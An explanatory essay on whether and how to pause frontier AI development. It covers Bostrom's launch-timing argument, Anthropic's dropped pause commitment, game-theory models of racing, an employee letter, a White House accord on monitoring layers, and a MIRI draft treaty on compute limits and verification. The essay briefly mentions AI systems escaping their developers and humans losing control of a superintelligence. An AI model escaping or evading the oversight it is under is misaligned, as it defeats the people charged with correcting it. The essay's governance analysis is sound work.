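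Bostrom also considers tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its risk, so a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe passes four times out of five. Even these weak tests improved the expected outcome in all eight scenarios. On average, they led to earlier launches in some scenarios and later launches in others. Deciding when to launch as results come in can therefore be better than fixing the length of a pause in advance, if the people in charge are willing to act on bad results.

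Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as a defence of accelerating AI, and calls that position "abhorrent". He is 58 and fears dying in an AI catastrophe before he is 65. His criticism applies more to Bostrom's advice to reach the capability quickly than to the pause Bostrom recommends afterwards. Bostrom says the analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. He has argued elsewhere that very long delays can be best if future generations count and the delay makes extinction less likely.

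Even people who care only about those alive now would disagree about the best date. On Bostrom's reasoning, people who are old or seriously ill should want an earlier launch than the young and healthy, because they are less likely to survive the wait. Medical progress could narrow this difference. If other research, perhaps with the help of existing AI, were about to cut the death rate from ageing by 90%, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years. One critic complained that he never estimates how likely such an advance is, although it could change his conclusion completely.

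Bostrom also worries that a pause might never end. If the people who decide are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may have its own reasons to wait a few more decades. He expects competition to prevent this in most cases, but a pause that included everyone would remove that competition.

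## Does a pause help if rivals carry on?

Bostrom expects competition to keep a pause from lasting forever, but competition could also make a pause useless or harmful. In February 2026, Anthropic gave this as a reason for withdrawing its promise to pause. It argued that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one stopped to improve its safeguards while others continued without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet, but was likely enough to prepare for.

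Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision of Anthropic's policy, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that rivals might not follow a company that paused while the evidence was still unclear, because people would probably think it was raising a false alarm. Karnofsky calls this period of unclear evidence a "grey zone", and it may last a long time. Anthropic's unclear results on biological weapons are an example.

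### When is it worse to stop alone?

A model with invented numbers shows when Anthropic's argument works. Two companies are racing to build a very capable system, and only the first system built matters. The careful leader's system would carry a 20% chance of disaster, which falls by one percentage point for each month the leader pauses to work on safety. The careless rival's system would carry a 30% chance. The leader is considering a six-month pause.

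| What the leader does | Risk if the rival carries on | Risk if the rival also pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Carries on | 20% | 20% |
| Pauses with a 12-month lead | 14% | 14% |
| Pauses with a three-month lead | 30% | 14% |

With a 12-month lead, the leader should pause whatever the rival does, because it will still finish first. With a three-month lead, the decision depends on the chance q that the rival follows. The overall risk after pausing is

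14% × q + 30% × (1 − q),

which is below 20% only if q is above 62.5%. If the rival is as likely to follow as not, the pause raises the risk to 22%.

The leader could also pause for slightly less than three months. It would then finish first even if the rival never stopped, with a risk of about 17%. A leader can always use its lead to improve safety if it knows how large the lead is, but that is hard to judge when rivals keep their best models private.

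The result also depends on how careless the rival is. If the rival's system carried a 50% risk, the leader would need to be 83% sure that the rival would pause too. If the rival was as careful as the leader, the leader finishing second would not make the world less safe, and any chance of the rival pausing too would justify the pause. Companies therefore have a reason to think badly of their competitors' safeguards, since each can then tell itself that it has to stay ahead.

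### Would others follow, and does it matter?

Some evidence suggests that companies copy one another's precautions. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted policies broadly similar to its first scaling policy within a few months of its release in 2023. Amodei says this copying happens partly through recruiting. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and those companies often then become interested in the practice.

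But a company gives up much less by publishing a policy than by stopping a training run. OpenAI and Anthropic paused in the summer of 2026 mainly because of their own incidents, so those pauses don't show whether either company would stop because the other had. Karnofsky accepts that a company's best option could one day be to pause alone to "sound the alarm", depending on the evidence and the politics at the time, but he doesn't want a company to commit to this in advance.

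METR suggested a compromise in 2023. A company that kept going only because its rivals did would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. This would at least give governments a clear warning, although companies would be reluctant to admit this.

In the model above, only the first system could cause a disaster. If each system could cause one independently, for example by helping terrorists or escaping from its developer, the chance of at least one disaster would be 44% if both companies carried on. If the leader paused for six months and cut its own risk to 14%, the total would fall to about 40%, even if the rival finished first. When each system adds a separate risk, a company that reduces its own risk lowers the total, whatever its rivals do.

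A developer can't morally justify doing harm by pointing out that a rival would do it anyway, just as a factory can't justify poisoning a river because the factory upstream would. Anthropic accepts this up to a point. According to GovAI, it still commits to maintaining certain protections against chemical and biological weapons regardless of what its competitors do. But it no longer promises to stop if stronger protections prove too hard to provide alone. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi endorses a description of Anthropic as having "stopped pretending to have red lines at which they will unilaterally pause".

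### Why a promise might not be enough

Axios calls the companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing even though all would be safer if they slowed down together. Whether this is right depends on how much the companies want to win.

Suppose two equally careful companies are level. The risk is 20% if they race and 14% if both pause for six months. If only one pauses, the other finishes first and the risk stays at 20%. Each percentage point of risk counts as a loss of 1 for each company, and finishing first counts as a gain of 14. When the companies are level, each has an even chance of finishing first, which is worth 7.

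| | B pauses | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A −7, B −7 | A −20, B −6 |
| **A carries on** | A −6, B −20 | A −13, B −13 |

Each company does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, so both carry on and end up at −13, when they could have had −7 if both had paused. If they promised each other to pause, each would still gain by breaking the promise.

If winning were worth only 8, a company that expected the other to pause would do best to pause as well, scoring −10 instead of −12. Companies that fear disaster enough may therefore need little more than a reliable way to check that their rivals have really stopped, while companies that care mostly about winning also need penalties.

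### The letter, the three steps and the accord

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. The signatories ask only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They do not ask any company to slow down now or specify what should trigger a slowdown later. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network says the signatories he had spoken to "don't want a pause" but want to have the option.

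The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, roughly 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed by that evening, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and its AI division, DeepMind. Thezvi thinks the cautious wording helped because people could sign without agreeing on how dangerous AI is or when to act. Nate Soares of MIRI called the wording "softpedaling". He argued that a bridge would close at once if engineers disagreed over whether its chance of causing a catastrophe was 2–20% or 90%.

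In September, Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded outside evaluators the access of an employee. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

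The evaluators are there partly so that companies can trust one another's promises under the second step. In November, Amodei added an outline for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

The US government has preferred to let companies regulate themselves. On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's new term for AI in general). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the four layers of oversight that the companies agreed to set up. They will monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of the whole system.

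None of this limits how fast the companies can develop AI, and the accord is voluntary. Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The US government had already held models back. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks earlier in the year to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The government acted with few published rules, so other companies had little basis for predicting when it would do so again.

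### A draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI propose a far stricter plan in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would apply to new runs well below the present frontier. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still work on specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

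The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues' suggested conditions for ending it include a record of alignment researchers solving problems over several years, and strong controls on misuse. Members would first respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then use other means to disrupt a dangerous project. Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would give up its lead, that everyone would lose some benefits of AI, and that no government is ready to sign. They therefore suggest building up to the full agreement in stages, starting with transparency.

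The AI Futures Project wants a slower race instead of a halt. Axios' *First look* describes the group's plan for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China that would delay superintelligence to 2040. Several companies in different countries would keep making progress but disclose everything except their models' weights.

### Can anyone check compliance?

The chips used to train frontier models are expensive and come from few suppliers, which makes them easier to monitor. Under the draft treaty, governments would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence and whistleblowers, and track new ones as they were made. Nobody could keep more computing power outside a monitored site than 16 Nvidia H100 chips provide. Those chips were worth about $500,000 in 2025.

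A rough calculation shows why the limit is so low. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 chips would need about two years for a run of 10²⁴ operations. A hidden cluster of 1,600 chips could finish it in about a week.

Inspectors would also have to find out how the chips at monitored sites were being used. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to distinguish training a model from running one. Reinforcement learning makes this harder, because much of it consists of running a model on practice tasks, which looks a lot like ordinary use. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuous physical access until engineers have developed tamper-resistant controls for the chips. This access could expose commercial and military secrets.

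A short pause by a few American companies should be much easier to verify. Evaluators embedded in the companies could examine computing records and talk to staff without searching the world for chips. But they could not rule out a secret project in another country, and one such project would be enough to undermine a long halt.

### Better algorithms and fewer chips

Counting chips works only if dangerous systems require a lot of them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After four years at that rate, the 16 chips that once needed two years to train a model could train an equally capable one in about nine days. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the network design behind current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

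The draft treaty would therefore restrict research into better general-purpose AI. Scher and colleagues admit that such restrictions are normally a bad idea. They think governments could enforce them because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would interview researchers and check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. These measures offer weaker protection than counting chips, because a good idea may leave no physical trace until somebody uses it.

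AI is also making the treaty harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues warn that once models can do much of AI research, governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. Axios reports that Claude was already writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code by June 2026. Writing code is only part of research, but a treaty that left companies free to use all their current models might no longer be enough.

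### What if China carries on?

Amodei rejects a general pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

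The objection that rivals would carry on is serious for a long American pause without a deal, but not for a short one. A full stop of six weeks would use up about a quarter of a six-month lead over China. Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay should use up far less because the company's other research continued, but for the same reason the delay gains little time.

The value of a lead is also disputed. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". A slightly better model does not automatically bring military domination, because energy, manufacturing and alliances matter too. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of these, and a country gains nothing by being the first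 to build a system it is likely to lose control of.

That gives the two governments some shared interest, even if they don't trust each other. Dean Ball, who signed the letter while working at OpenAI, thinks an agreement between the two would be enough to start with. So far the governments have taken much smaller steps, including one towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

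### Antitrust and self-interest

Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back better products. An agreement to delay new models could break it, even if the companies' motives were good. Each company can legally pause on its own, but its rivals may then carry on. A government could solve this by ordering the pause itself or by exempting the agreement from competition law.

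Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". A government-supervised exemption limited to safety tests and the timing of training runs would be harder to abuse than one that let companies discuss products and prices.

Critics also suspect that the leading companies want to protect their position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Karpf agrees that a commercial race is dangerous, but does not want the companies to police themselves.

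Whether a rule helps the leader depends on its design. A cap that stops only the most advanced models hurts the leader most, because it gives everyone else time to catch up. Requiring expensive audits of every developer would help the leader, because only large companies can afford them. Anthropic recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary compliance work, which would reduce this problem. Anthropic's interests are still a good reason for somebody else to write the rules, but they don't make its argument about competition wrong.

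### Who wants to stop now?

Scher and colleagues, Lifland and Davidmanheim all want a halt as soon as possible, though they differ on its form. Scher and colleagues' main reason is that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Waiting would also let more chips spread around the world, making a later halt harder to enforce.

Most of the letter's signatories seem to want the means to slow down later. Ball does not know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary, but thinks it would be negligent not to have a plan for one. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thinks the world may soon urgently need an international slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Amodei wants to slow down now, but opposes a complete stop because he believes developers can build AI safely and that its benefits are too great to give up.

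The Trump administration comes closest to opposing both a pause and preparations for one, although the accord leaves room for later laws. Trump treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy and has promised not to "stifle" the technology. His adviser David Sacks presented the accord as proof that the companies were taking responsibility. A lot of money is also at stake, since Axios links roughly 40% of the stock market to expectations about AI.

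Some people oppose even preparing for a slowdown because they fear that international controls would lead to tyranny. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse the power to track chips and monitor researchers. But they think the present race poses a greater risk of tyranny, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence.
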